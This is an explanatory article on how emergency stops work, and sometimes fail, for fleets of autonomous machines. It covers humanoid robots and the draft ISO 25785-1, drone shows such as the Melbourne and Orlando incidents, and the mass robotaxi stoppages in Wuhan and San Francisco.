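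The team tested loss of communication in four ways, three times each: switching off the access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired uplink and stopping the safety controller. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

This is encouraging, but twelve trials without a fall are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fall rate of up to 22%. The four methods also left the robot's own computer running. A crash of that computer or of the balancing software would have been a much harder test.

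Ding and colleagues do not claim a PL e or SIL 3 rating for the complete system. They also exclude the robot's own laser-scanner stop from the safety argument, because nobody has established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the robot. They leave nuisance stops, availability, tolerance of lost messages and a full curve of stopping distances to a later study. They also leave operation across several access points, which a robot would need in a real warehouse, to that study.

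### Sinking, collapsing, kneeling and rolling

Some robots don't actively balance after an emergency stop. The RBQ, a four-legged robot from the Korean maker Rainbow Robotics, has a stop button on its rear that puts every joint into high damping. The joints then resist movement, as a door closer does, but accept no commands, and the robot may settle to the floor. This suits a four-legged robot because its body can sink between its feet. A two-legged robot with damped joints could still tip over its toes, because damping slows the joints but doesn't keep the centre of mass above the feet.

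The RBQ's phone or tablet app also has an emergency control, which cuts power to all motors. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* warns that the legs do not lock afterwards, so the robot can slide, roll or fall on a slope or stairs. The robot therefore has two emergency controls that do different things, and the person furthest away may have the harsher one. The recovery instructions are to release the button, restore the robot's posture and then find the cause. It would be safer to find the cause first, because standing up moves the robot.

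Neura Robotics, a German company, has designed a controlled collapse for its 80-kilogram humanoid, the 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that the robot first tries to regain its balance after a fault such as a failed knee joint. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. A vertical collapse should endanger a smaller area than a fall at full length. But the robot needs some working joints and a computer to coordinate them, and the company's description includes no test results.

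Kneeling when a person approaches would give a humanoid something closer to a true category 1 stop. With its knees, shins and feet on the floor, a suitably built robot can lose power without toppling. But if kneeling takes three seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.8 metres in that time, so the sensors have to recognise people about five metres away, and that recognition becomes part of the safety function. The robot also needs its balance control while it kneels, so kneeling early is safer than kneeling in response to a fault. However, a robot in a busy aisle might then spend much of the day kneeling.

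Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids the problem by putting long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the same newspaper that the robot "will not fall". This is plausible at rest on a level floor. During braking, a wheeled robot tips forward if its deceleration exceeds

a = g × b / h

where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels. With b at 0.25 metres and h at 0.5 metres, the limit is 4.9 m/s². If the robot lifts a heavy box and h rises to 1 metre, the limit falls to 2.5 m/s². The emergency stop therefore has to brake gently enough for the worst load. Even so, for a flat warehouse floor, wheels are the easiest way to make a robot with arms safe without power. Legs are worth their extra risk mainly where there are steps or rough ground.

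### What a fleet of humanoids adds

A small chance of falling matters more when hundreds of robots stop together. If one stop in 100 ended in a fall, a signal to 500 walking robots would cause five falls on average. Nuisance stops, which happen when there is no real danger, would cause more. The example fleet of 500 carts had a nuisance stop every three hours. At the same rate, nuisance stops among 500 humanoids would cause a fall about every 12 days.

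Walking robots also need more space than carts, because one that topples can knock over a neighbour within its own height or land across an escape route. Standing also drains the battery, so if the whole fleet stops for several hours, each robot has to kneel or sit before its charge runs out. The software that lowers it has to be trustworthy while the stop is still in force.

Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, told a trade show that humanoid makers did not "even have the basic" red-button stop (Tech Briefs, 2025). She also said that no humanoid was "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without working on the same object. She argued that carts avoid people by keeping their distance from everything, but a humanoid has to touch things to be useful. By mid-2026, Digit robots were working at an auto-parts factory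 inside a Plexiglas cage, which protects people outside it even if a robot falls.

Agility now says that its next model, Digit 5, will work without a cage. It is due to ship in 2027, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*. The plan combines the robot's own detection of people with a FORT Robotics safety pendant that lets a human manager stop a robot, and systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. Koetsier presents these as layers of protection for a whole fleet, but his summary doesn't explain whether one press of the pendant can stop all 500 robots or what posture they would end up in.

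Agility is also building its person-detection system on NVIDIA safety hardware. The module includes a separate safety processor, which has its own power supply and clock and which NVIDIA describes as capable of SIL 3. Such a processor could provide the safety-rated computer that the robot in the Siemens cell lacks. It could receive a stop message reliably even if the main computer had crashed, but the robot would still need balancing software to carry out the stop. NVIDIA's laboratory inspects Digit's safety software before an outside body certifies it. Because NVIDIA has an interest in the result, the outside certificate will be stronger evidence of safety.

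NVIDIA also offers a design in which cameras around the building track people and can stop or slow robots. When the cameras show that an area is clear, the system can temporarily mute a robot's onboard safety functions, and it restores those functions if the images become unreliable. NVIDIA's worked example is a forklift loading a trailer. For humanoids, muting would create a fleet-wide risk, because one camera system that wrongly reports an empty area could remove a layer of protection from every robot there.

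Bivans, whose company supplies the pendant, wants humanoids to use a graded response instead of a sudden stop. He also proposes that a robot warn neighbouring robots and devices worn by people milliseconds before it loses its balance. Another robot might react in that time, but a person needs several hundred milliseconds just to start moving, so the warning would come too late for people unless the robot predicted the fall much earlier.

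### ISO 25785-1

ISO 25785-1, the standard meant to settle these questions, is still a draft. It will cover industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. ISO lists it as a committee draft under review, an early stage before the wider vote by national standards bodies.

ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, which leads to publication around May 2028. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) attributes this timetable to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the trade association A3 and spoke at a Korean conference. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the panel expects to publish by mid-2028. If Agility keeps to its plan, Digit 5 will reach customers before the standard is published.

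DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Its scope excludes several settings, including freezers, explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites and the handling of molten metal.

Robot makers play a large part in the work. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and Kevin Reese of Agility help lead the US delegation, along with Franklin. These companies know better than most how their machines fail, but they also have an interest in rules that their existing robots can meet.

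ISO 25785-1 will be a type C standard, meaning one written for a particular kind of machine. Type C standards take precedence over general ones, such as ISO 13850, where the two differ. The committee could therefore allow an emergency stop that leaves a robot standing under power, which would resolve the conflict over stop categories. The standard would then also need to limit how often the balancing may fail, because otherwise it would allow robots to stay powered without ensuring that they stay upright.

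The standard applies to industrial environments. A humanoid that entertains diners falls outside it.

### Who can reach the trigger

In March 2026, a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, sent chopsticks and sauce flying from a customer's table. A worker tried to restrain it while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in the robot's app, according to Jacobs in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*. Two colleagues came to help, and the robot kept marching in place while all three held it. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant* reports that staff eventually deactivated the robot, which froze in the middle of a dance move. Nobody was hurt.

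The company said the robot was not malfunctioning but stood closer to diners than usual. The customer who filmed it also thought it was just too close to the table. Fox 11 Los Angeles considered the cause unclear. If the company is right, a system that monitors the robot for internal faults would have found none, because the robot was performing its routine correctly but too close to the table. Only a sensor that detected the table or the people, or a person with a working control, could have stopped it.

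A phone is a poor emergency control. The user needs the app and has to unlock the phone, connect to the right robot and find the stop command, all while keeping clear of moving arms. Any of these steps can fail, and a bystander can't do any of them. If there are several robots in the room, the user may also pick the wrong one from the list.

One online commenter asked why the robot had no big red power-off button on its back. A button would have been quicker, but cutting the power could have dropped the robot onto the workers or onto a table of hot broth. The button should start a controlled halt instead. There should also be a way to stop the robot from a distance, since pressing a button on it means stepping within reach of the arms. One person can wear a pendant, and a fixed button nearby gives everyone else a chance to stop the robot. If the fixed button stops every robot in the room,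 nobody has to work out which robot it controls.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), he alleges that Figure dropped a project to certify the robots' emergency stop and a physical safety feature whose appearance an engineer disliked. He also alleges that employees stood near the robots without reliable emergency stop controls.

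The law firm DDG reports in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that Gruendel had advised Figure in writing to keep a certified emergency stop. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed warnings. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, the company says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods, which it will discredit in court.

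The accounts of the complaint do not explain what the certificate would have covered. If the Siemens analysis is right, Figure could have certified the button and the electronics behind it, but probably not the whole process of bringing the robot to a balanced stand. Certifying those parts would still have been worthwhile, because the stop signal would at least have reached the robot reliably when a worker pressed the button.

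The case may never establish what happened to the certification. Gruendel is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination, and one of the California laws he relies on protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, so he could win without proving that the robots were unsafe. Figure could defeat the claims by showing that it dismissed him for other reasons. When Kalil wrote about the case in 2025, Figure had not filed a response. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled or the parties have settled, and the allegation about the emergency stop remains unproven.

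## Drones that must land, return or fall

A drone needs power to stay in the air, so it can't stop where it is and switch off. An emergency stop for a drone is a choice of how to bring it down, and the best choice depends on the battery, the wind and what is underneath.

### Hover, land, return or cut the motors

A drone with several rotors can respond to a stop command in four ways:

| Response | What it needs | When it is the wrong choice |
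| --- | --- | --- |
| Hover | An accurate position, battery charge and wind within the drone's limit | The battery is low, the position is wrong or the wind is too strong |
| Land in place | A height reading, charge for the descent and clear ground below | The drone is over water, traffic or a crowd |
| Return to a set point | An accurate position, charge for the trip, a clear path and a free landing spot | Buildings or other drones are in the way |
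| Cut the motors | A working command path to the motors | Someone could be underneath, unless letting the drone fly on is more dangerous |

Under the stop categories used for machinery, cutting a drone's motors is a category 0 stop, landing and then switching off is category 1, and hovering is category 2. Hovering gives the pilot time to think, but only until the battery runs out.

A drone that loses its radio link needs instructions loaded before take-off. A warehouse cart can stop on the spot when its heartbeat signal goes missing, but a drone needs a sequence of actions. For example, it might hover for ten seconds in case the link comes back, then fly home, and land wherever it is if the battery runs low. If it has also lost its satellite position, it can't find its way home and has to land or fall. Once it has started home, the stop should latch, so that the drone doesn't resume its task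 if the link returns.

### Melbourne, where the stop came too late

On 14 July 2023, a show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne lost 427 of its 500 drones. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

Each drone weighed 725 grams and flew its own list of timed waypoints, at times only about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another. A laptop monitored and commanded all of them over Wi-Fi. The pilot could order one drone or the whole fleet to hover, return or land. A hand controller had a kill switch that cut the motors, but the crew first had to link it to the drones they wanted to stop. A drone that crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, would automatically turn back, or shut down its motors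 if it stayed outside.

The drones' wind limit was 8 m/s, or 15.6 knots. The crew measured 12 to 14 knots on the ground before the show but didn't measure the wind at show height, where it turned out to be more than twice the limit. The laptop displayed the wind speed the drones were encountering, but the pilot didn't know about this display, and it had no alarm.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the show, and a ten-second countdown begins |
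| About 18:30:40 | The laptop shows 45 drones out of position, and 78 more follow within 30 seconds |
| 18:31:11 | The drones move out over the water as programmed, and within 30 seconds more than half have errors |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders a hover without having selected any drones, so the command fails |
| 18:31:48 | A second hover command reaches every connected drone |
| 18:31:55 | The pilot identifies a drone flying away and has the copilot cut its motors |
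| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | The laptop loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| 18:40:11 | The last working drone returns |

The second hover command got through, but many of the drones couldn't hold their position in the wind. By then, landing in place meant landing in the harbour, and the ATSB considers that returning the whole fleet would probably have caused many collisions. The pilot did bring back seven drones that were still trying to fly the show.

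Landing would have been a much better option a minute earlier. Until 18:31:11 the drones were in layers above the launch grid, so many would probably have come down on the wharf, some of them damaged. About a quarter had position errors by then, but the programme moved the fleet out anyway. If the drones had needed the pilot's permission to leave the launch area, they would have stayed over land by default.

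The failed hover command also wasted five seconds. An emergency control should stop the whole fleet with one action, without making the pilot select the drones first.

The operator has since added several go/no-go points to the launch sequence. It also sends up single drones to measure the wind, requires two approved pilots at every show and limits interruptions while the pilots prepare. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alarm. The manufacturer replied that this was technically possible and that it was considering the change.

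### Orlando, where the pilot let the show go on

On 21 December 2024, drones collided at the start of a 500-drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* found that the crew from Sky Elements, the operator, had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. The show was also rotated by 7 degrees.

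The NTSB published its final report in September 2026. According to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), the crew had also set the centre of the show about 5 metres from the right place, and the misalignment brought the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The geofence made this slightly worse. Twelve days earlier, the company had reduced the gap between the show and its geofence from 5 metres to 1, which kept stray drones closer to the show, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting.

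The pilot could have paused the show, but he told investigators that he judged it safer to let it continue. Pausing took several steps, he said, and he would then have had to recover the drones from among the planned flight paths. FOX 35 Orlando reports that he lost control of 43 drones. The rest finished the show and landed.

A pause would probably not have saved the boy, because the drone that hit him was in the air for less than a minute. But because the show continued, about 450 drones kept flying too close to the crowd. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, thought pausing was more dangerous than continuing, and if he was right, the fleet had no usable emergency stop.

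Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, an independent check of the show's settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. These changes should prevent similar mistakes before take-off, but they don't make it easier to stop a fleet in the air. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show.

### Bringing the whole fleet home

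A drone show in Sydney on 25 May 2026 may be an example of a fleet stop that mostly worked. The operator, Skymagic, said an unforeseen change in radio frequency made some drones' positions inaccurate, which triggered automatic landings. According to the company's statement, quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the pilots then ordered the fleet to hover, assessed the problem and returned the unaffected drones to base.

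The Vivid Sydney show lost 89 of its 1,000 drones, but nobody was hurt. *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove) reports that six came down on boardwalks and a bridge. Skymagic, the operator, says no drone crossed the safety boundary, which can be true only if the boundary enclosed those places. The ATSB (2026) expects to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026. Until then, the evidence that the stop worked comes mainly from Skymagic.

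A fleet needs a plan for all its drones to return at once. If 500 drones flew back at different heights, spaced 1.5 metres apart, the stack would be about 750 metres tall, far above the 120-metre limit that applied in Melbourne. If they all used the same height and landed one at a time, three seconds apart, the last would land after about 25 minutes.

Returning in groups is more practical. The 500 drones could form ten layers of 50, with 5 metres between layers and enough space between the drones within each layer. The lowest layer goes first, so that no drone has to descend through another layer. If each layer takes 90 seconds to fly back and land on separate spots, and the layers leave 40 seconds apart, the return takes

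9 × 40 + 90 = 450 seconds

or seven and a half minutes. If the pilot first spends two minutes assessing the problem, the last drone lands nine and a half minutes after the stop.

The drones in Melbourne had a designed show time of 16 to 18 minutes. If they had only 16 minutes, they could complete this return only if the stop came within the first six and a half minutes. After a stop in the ninth minute, the last drone would land at 18 minutes 30 seconds. It might still have enough charge to land, since the maximum hovering time was about 26 minutes, but wind or an old battery could remove that margin. The operator should therefore calculate the battery reserve for a stop at the worst moment in the show, which requires much more than a normal ending.

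Drones with faulty position data can't return with the others and have to land where they are, so the area under the show has to stay clear until the last drone has landed.

### How far a drone falls

Without air resistance, a drone whose motors stop at height h falls for

t = √(2h / g)

Without air resistance, a drone falling from 100 metres reaches the ground in about 4.5 seconds and hits it at 44 m/s or more. If the drone was moving forward at 10 m/s, it travels about 45 metres in that time. Air resistance slows the drone's forward and downward motion, but the longer fall gives the wind more time to carry it.

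In March 2025, one of 540 show drones in Durham, England, climbed out of formation to 196 metres. Its motors cut automatically because it was outside the geofence. The UK air accident investigators, AAIB (2025), report that it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the cleared area, which extended 60 metres from the flight area. Without air resistance, a fall from 196 metres takes 6.3 seconds, so the drone would have needed a sideways speed of about 17 m/s to land at least 110 metres outside the flight area. It had probably drifted before the motors cut, or the wind carried it during a slower fall. A safety zone calculated for a show's planned height can be too small for a drone that climbs above it.

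The drone that hit the boy in Orlando had climbed to about 138 feet (42 metres). A fall from that height without air resistance would reach 64 mph, but FOX 35 Orlando reports a top speed of 66 mph before the drone crossed the geofence. If both figures are accurate, its motors were probably adding speed on the way down. At 66 mph, a drone crosses the 4 metres between the old geofence setting and the new one in 0.14 seconds, so the tighter setting would have helped very little. A geofence would protect people better if it triggered when the drone's predicted landing point left the safe area, even if the drone was still inside.

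### Flight termination on test ranges

Military and rocket test ranges have long used flight termination systems to stop vehicles that go off course. The system may shut down a rocket's engine or set off an explosive charge. On an uncrewed aircraft, it may shut down the engine, move the control surfaces to force a descent or open a parachute. The aim is to bring the vehicle down inside the cleared area, even if that destroys it.

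The system is separate from the flight computer and typically has its own command receivers, often two, and its own batteries, so it still works if the vehicle's main computer or power supply fails. The receiver checks a code or a cryptographic signature to confirm that a command comes from the range. Usually the officer has to send one command to arm the system and another to terminate the flight, which makes an accidental termination less likely.

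US ranges commonly require a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, so the system should fail at most once in 1,000 commands. Proving this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, so engineers also rely on duplicate parts, component tests and analysis. As with the warehouse robots, some drones in a large fleet could still miss a command. If failures are independent, all the drones in a fleet of 500 would respond only about 61% of the time.

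Designers also have to decide whether the drone should terminate its flight when the termination receiver loses its signal, as with a heartbeat, or only when it receives a command. An unnecessary stop here destroys a working aircraft. One compromise is to terminate only after the signal has been lost for a set time, short enough that the aircraft can't leave the cleared area first. Terminating early is reasonable over an empty desert, but over a city it could drop a working drone on someone, so a controlled landing is usually better there.

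### When the drone cuts its own motors

With onboard automatic termination, a computer on the vehicle ends the flight without a signal from the ground if the vehicle exceeds position or speed limits that engineers set before the flight. The people responsible therefore decide in advance when termination is justified. A pilot watching the show can't delay termination by hesitating, but may also be unable to prevent it in a situation the engineers didn't anticipate, such as when people have entered the cleared area below.

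Automatic termination depends on accurate position estimates. In the Durham case, vibration, possibly from a worn motor, led to wrong satellite position and height estimates. The software calculated that the drone was descending and applied more thrust, which made it climb. If the geofence relies on the same estimates, the fault that sends a drone off course can also delay or prevent the motor cut. An independent position sensor would reduce this risk but add weight and cost to a drone of about a kilogram.

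A motor cut can also happen by mistake. In another accident in March 2025, a Phoenix Wings Orca drone crashed into woodland in Warwickshire after its motors shut down in flight. The AAIB found that a second pilot's controller was still in the motor-off position at take-off. The motors shut down because the two pilots' controls had lost synchronisation and the software had a bug. A stop that somebody has left switched on should prevent take-off, never take effect in the air.

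### Requirements in the United States and Europe

Part 107, the main set of US rules for small commercial drones, allows a pilot to fly only one drone at a time, so a drone show operator needs a waiver. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) grants one to Sky Elements and also allows the company to fly at night without the usual anti-collision lights. Part 107 requires the pilot to make sure the drone poses no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. It doesn't specify whether the drone should then hover, land, return or cut its motors, and it sets no limit on how often that response may fail.

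Part 107 also requires that most drones heavier than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) flown over people be unable to cause a worse injury than a rigid object delivering 11 or 25 foot-pounds (15 or 34 joules), depending on the drone's category. The Orlando drone weighed about a kilogram and hit at a reported 45 mph, with roughly 200 joules of energy. Cutting the motors is therefore unsafe above a crowd, although the drone's energy isn't directly comparable to the limits because part of it goes into breaking the drone.

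The EU regulates the drone's response more directly. Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of drone to have a predictable way to recover a lost link or, if that fails, to end the flight with less danger to others. Class C5 drones, which are meant for certain flights over cleared ground in populated areas, must also give the pilot a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control, forces the drone down and softens the impact, for instance with a parachute. Test ranges use a similar separation between flight control and termination. A light show usually needs its own authorisation from a national authority, which uses the operator's risk assessment to decide whether the planned stop is good enough for that site.

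## Robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan and San Francisco

A driverless taxi is easier to stop than a drone because it can brake within seconds and then stand still without power, but where it stops can be dangerous. On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis halted in traffic in Wuhan, China. Three months earlier, robotaxis in San Francisco had made almost 1,600 unplanned stops during a power cut. Neither event began with an emergency stop order.

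### Two hours on an elevated road

The Wuhan cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* puts it at "hundreds".

Police began receiving reports at 20:57 that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Later estimates range from 80 to about 200. TechNode (2026) reports that some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads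 with their hazard lights flashing.

Passengers had very different experiences of the in-car help function. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a Mr Lu, whose car stopped on an overpass with trucks speeding past on both sides. The SOS button didn't connect him to anyone, and his calls from the back-seat screen cut off every time. After nearly two hours, at about ten o'clock, the car drove itself to the shoulder. Lu still didn't dare get out until police and a company driver arrived at about eleven. These times suggest that his car stopped well before the first police report, unless they were heavily rounded.

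Another passenger, Ms Zhou, heard repeated warnings that her car had a problem and that she should not open the door. The car drove on for more than ten minutes and then stopped on an overpass. No company staff came, and a passing traffic officer helped her leave.

A third passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes without help, he pressed the SOS button, and somebody answered within seconds, told him it was a network fault and let him get out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone picked up.

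Passengers could open the doors, but this was little help to those stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. The stopped cars also put other drivers at risk. TechNode reports several rear-end collisions, and CarExpert, citing Automotive World, counts at least three accidents. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the authorities ruled that both sides shared liability for one collision with a stopped robotaxi.

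Officers and Apollo Go staff went from car to car until the early hours of 1 April, getting passengers out and towing vehicles away. The police then issued a statement saying their preliminary finding was that a system malfunction had caused the stoppage. They said all the passengers had left safely and nobody was hurt.

### What is known about the cause

The police statement is still the only published official finding, and it doesn't name the system that failed. The stops almost certainly had a shared cause, because independent faults don't stop 100 cars in one evening. There are three more specific explanations, none of them confirmed.

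An anonymous industry source told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that the cars had probably met an unexpected condition that triggered their safety self-checks. If so, the event was a mass protective stop, but this explanation does not identify the condition that so many cars met at the same time.

A lost connection could be that condition. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considers a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's servers more likely than a driving software failure. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the connection was lost, but cites no source. If this explanation is right, the cars reacted much as a warehouse cart does when its heartbeat signal is lost.

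The third explanation is that Baidu engineers ordered the cars to stop on the spot to collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, relaying Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports this as a preliminary conclusion. Carscoops attributes the claim to a single unnamed source. If it is true, the cars executed the command correctly, and the mistake was to let a routine engineering command halt so many cars in traffic.

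The passengers' accounts don't establish why the cars stopped. Several passengers were told it was a "network" problem, which fits a lost connection, but support staff might say that about almost any outage. Zhou's car drove for ten minutes with a fault warning, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden order to stop on the spot. At least one SOS call went through within seconds, so some cars could still reach the company, perhaps over a separate phone link.

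On 2 April, an employee of Wuhan's transport bureau said that the findings would be made public. NOWnews reported that investigators expected to finish by the end of May. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. FintecDaily found that this was still the case in early September.

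### The suspension and the return

Apollo Go's customer service first said that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on 1 April confirmed that the service was suspended across the city. Later that month, central government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis, and China stopped issuing new permits. Companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or expand to another city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Two competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, kept their existing services running.

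An industry-wide safety review ended in late June, and by late July the authorities had begun to issue permits again in some cities. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. The Star's report relies on anonymous sources and mentions no technical conditions, so it is unclear whether a company now has to prove that its cars can get off the road without a connection.

A planned national standard would require something close to this. Under the draft submitted for approval in June, an automated car would have to handle the situation with its own onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. The requirement would apply whether or not a lost connection caused the Wuhan stop.

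Apollo Go cars reappeared in Wuhan in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, people could book rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler roads, and says users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. Keeping the cars out of the city centre limits the harm if the fleet stops again, but it doesn't make another stop less likely. Baidu (2026) said in its August results that Apollo Go was strengthening its "safety and operational capabilities", but didn't say how.

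### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections and sometimes in the middle of them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. Sometimes the software sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but many requests arrived close together, and cars stood still while their requests waited in a backlog.

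Most of the figures below come from a March 2026 hearing at San Francisco's City Hall. The sources are The Voice of San Francisco and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

| What happened | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Waymo cars that entered the blackout area between noon and 23:00 | Just over 800 |
| Stops in that area | 1,593 |
| Waymo's remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | About 70 |
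| Calls from the city's emergency department to Waymo's hotline for first responders | 31 |
| Longest reported wait on that hotline | 53 minutes |
| Cars that people had to retrieve on site | At least 63 |
| Delay to one ambulance | 40 minutes |

SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026).

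Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo admitted at a state hearing in January to a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders. SFCTA counts at least three. In one, a robotaxi blocked firefighters on their way to the substation fire that caused the blackout.

Waymo could stop its whole fleet safely, and eventually did. The company paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It told the hearing that it hadn't paused earlier because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic. An earlier pause would have inconvenienced some riders, but it would probably have kept many cars out of the dark intersections.

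The blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo doesn't blame lost connections in its account. It could order the cars to park, so many of them must still have been reachable at that point.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections with fewer requests for confirmation. It has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At the March hearing it declined to say how many cars it has per remote worker or when it would have more capacity, so the software change looks more certain than the increase in staff.

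### When a stopped car is safe

For road vehicles, the safe state is called the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 4 system, like those in these robotaxis, has to reach that condition without a human taking over, while a Level 3 system requires a person who is ready to drive.

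A car stopped in a traffic lane is stable, but it may be in more danger than it was while moving. A driver approaching at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop. If a truck in front hides the robotaxi until the last moment, the driver may see it too late to stop in time.

The risk of a collision also grows the longer a car stays stopped. In a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, a car that stands for two hours forces about 2,000 drivers to stop or swerve. If 100 robotaxis each block such a lane for an hour, drivers have to avoid them 100,000 times. Even if only one in 50,000 of those attempts fails, there would be two collisions.

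Smith, a law scholar who works on automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition needs a minimum standard. He would arguably classify a system as Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, to wait for remote help. This seems right, because a system that depends on somebody else to get it out of traffic hasn't finished dealing with the problem.

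Braking in the lane can still be the best choice when a car can no longer steer or detect what is around it, but it shouldn't be the standard response to faults that leave the car able to drive. Waymo said its cars in San Francisco were waiting for permission to continue, and a car doesn't need to park if the wait is expected to be brief. This differs from the account of The Paper's source, who compared Wuhan with San Francisco and said that Waymo's cars had also carried out a "minimal risk strategy".

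### How a local safeguard stops a fleet

A self-check that ends the trip is a sensible safeguard for one car with a real fault. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, reports on an analysis of the Wuhan stoppage by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which argued that stopping may be correct for each car, but that dozens of cars stopping together endanger the city's traffic.

A shared server is the simplest cause of many robotaxis stopping together. If every car needs regular contact with one server, a server crash or a bad software update can halt them all. If 1,000 cars are split evenly among ten independent servers, one server crash stops only about 100 cars, much as fenced zones limit a stop in a warehouse. But the servers are independent only if engineers also update them at different times and connect them through separate networks.

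Running the same self-check on every car has a similar effect. Suppose the software ends a trip whenever the car has had no contact for ten seconds. One car in a tunnel may stop unnecessarily, but a twelve-second network failure stops every car on that network. The limit could be much longer if the car can drive safely without contact, as a Level 4 car is supposed to.

If the report about Baidu's engineers is correct, a third weakness was that one command could reach too many cars. An operator could limit a data-collection command to stopping one or two parked cars at a time. The real emergency stop should be a separate command without that limit.

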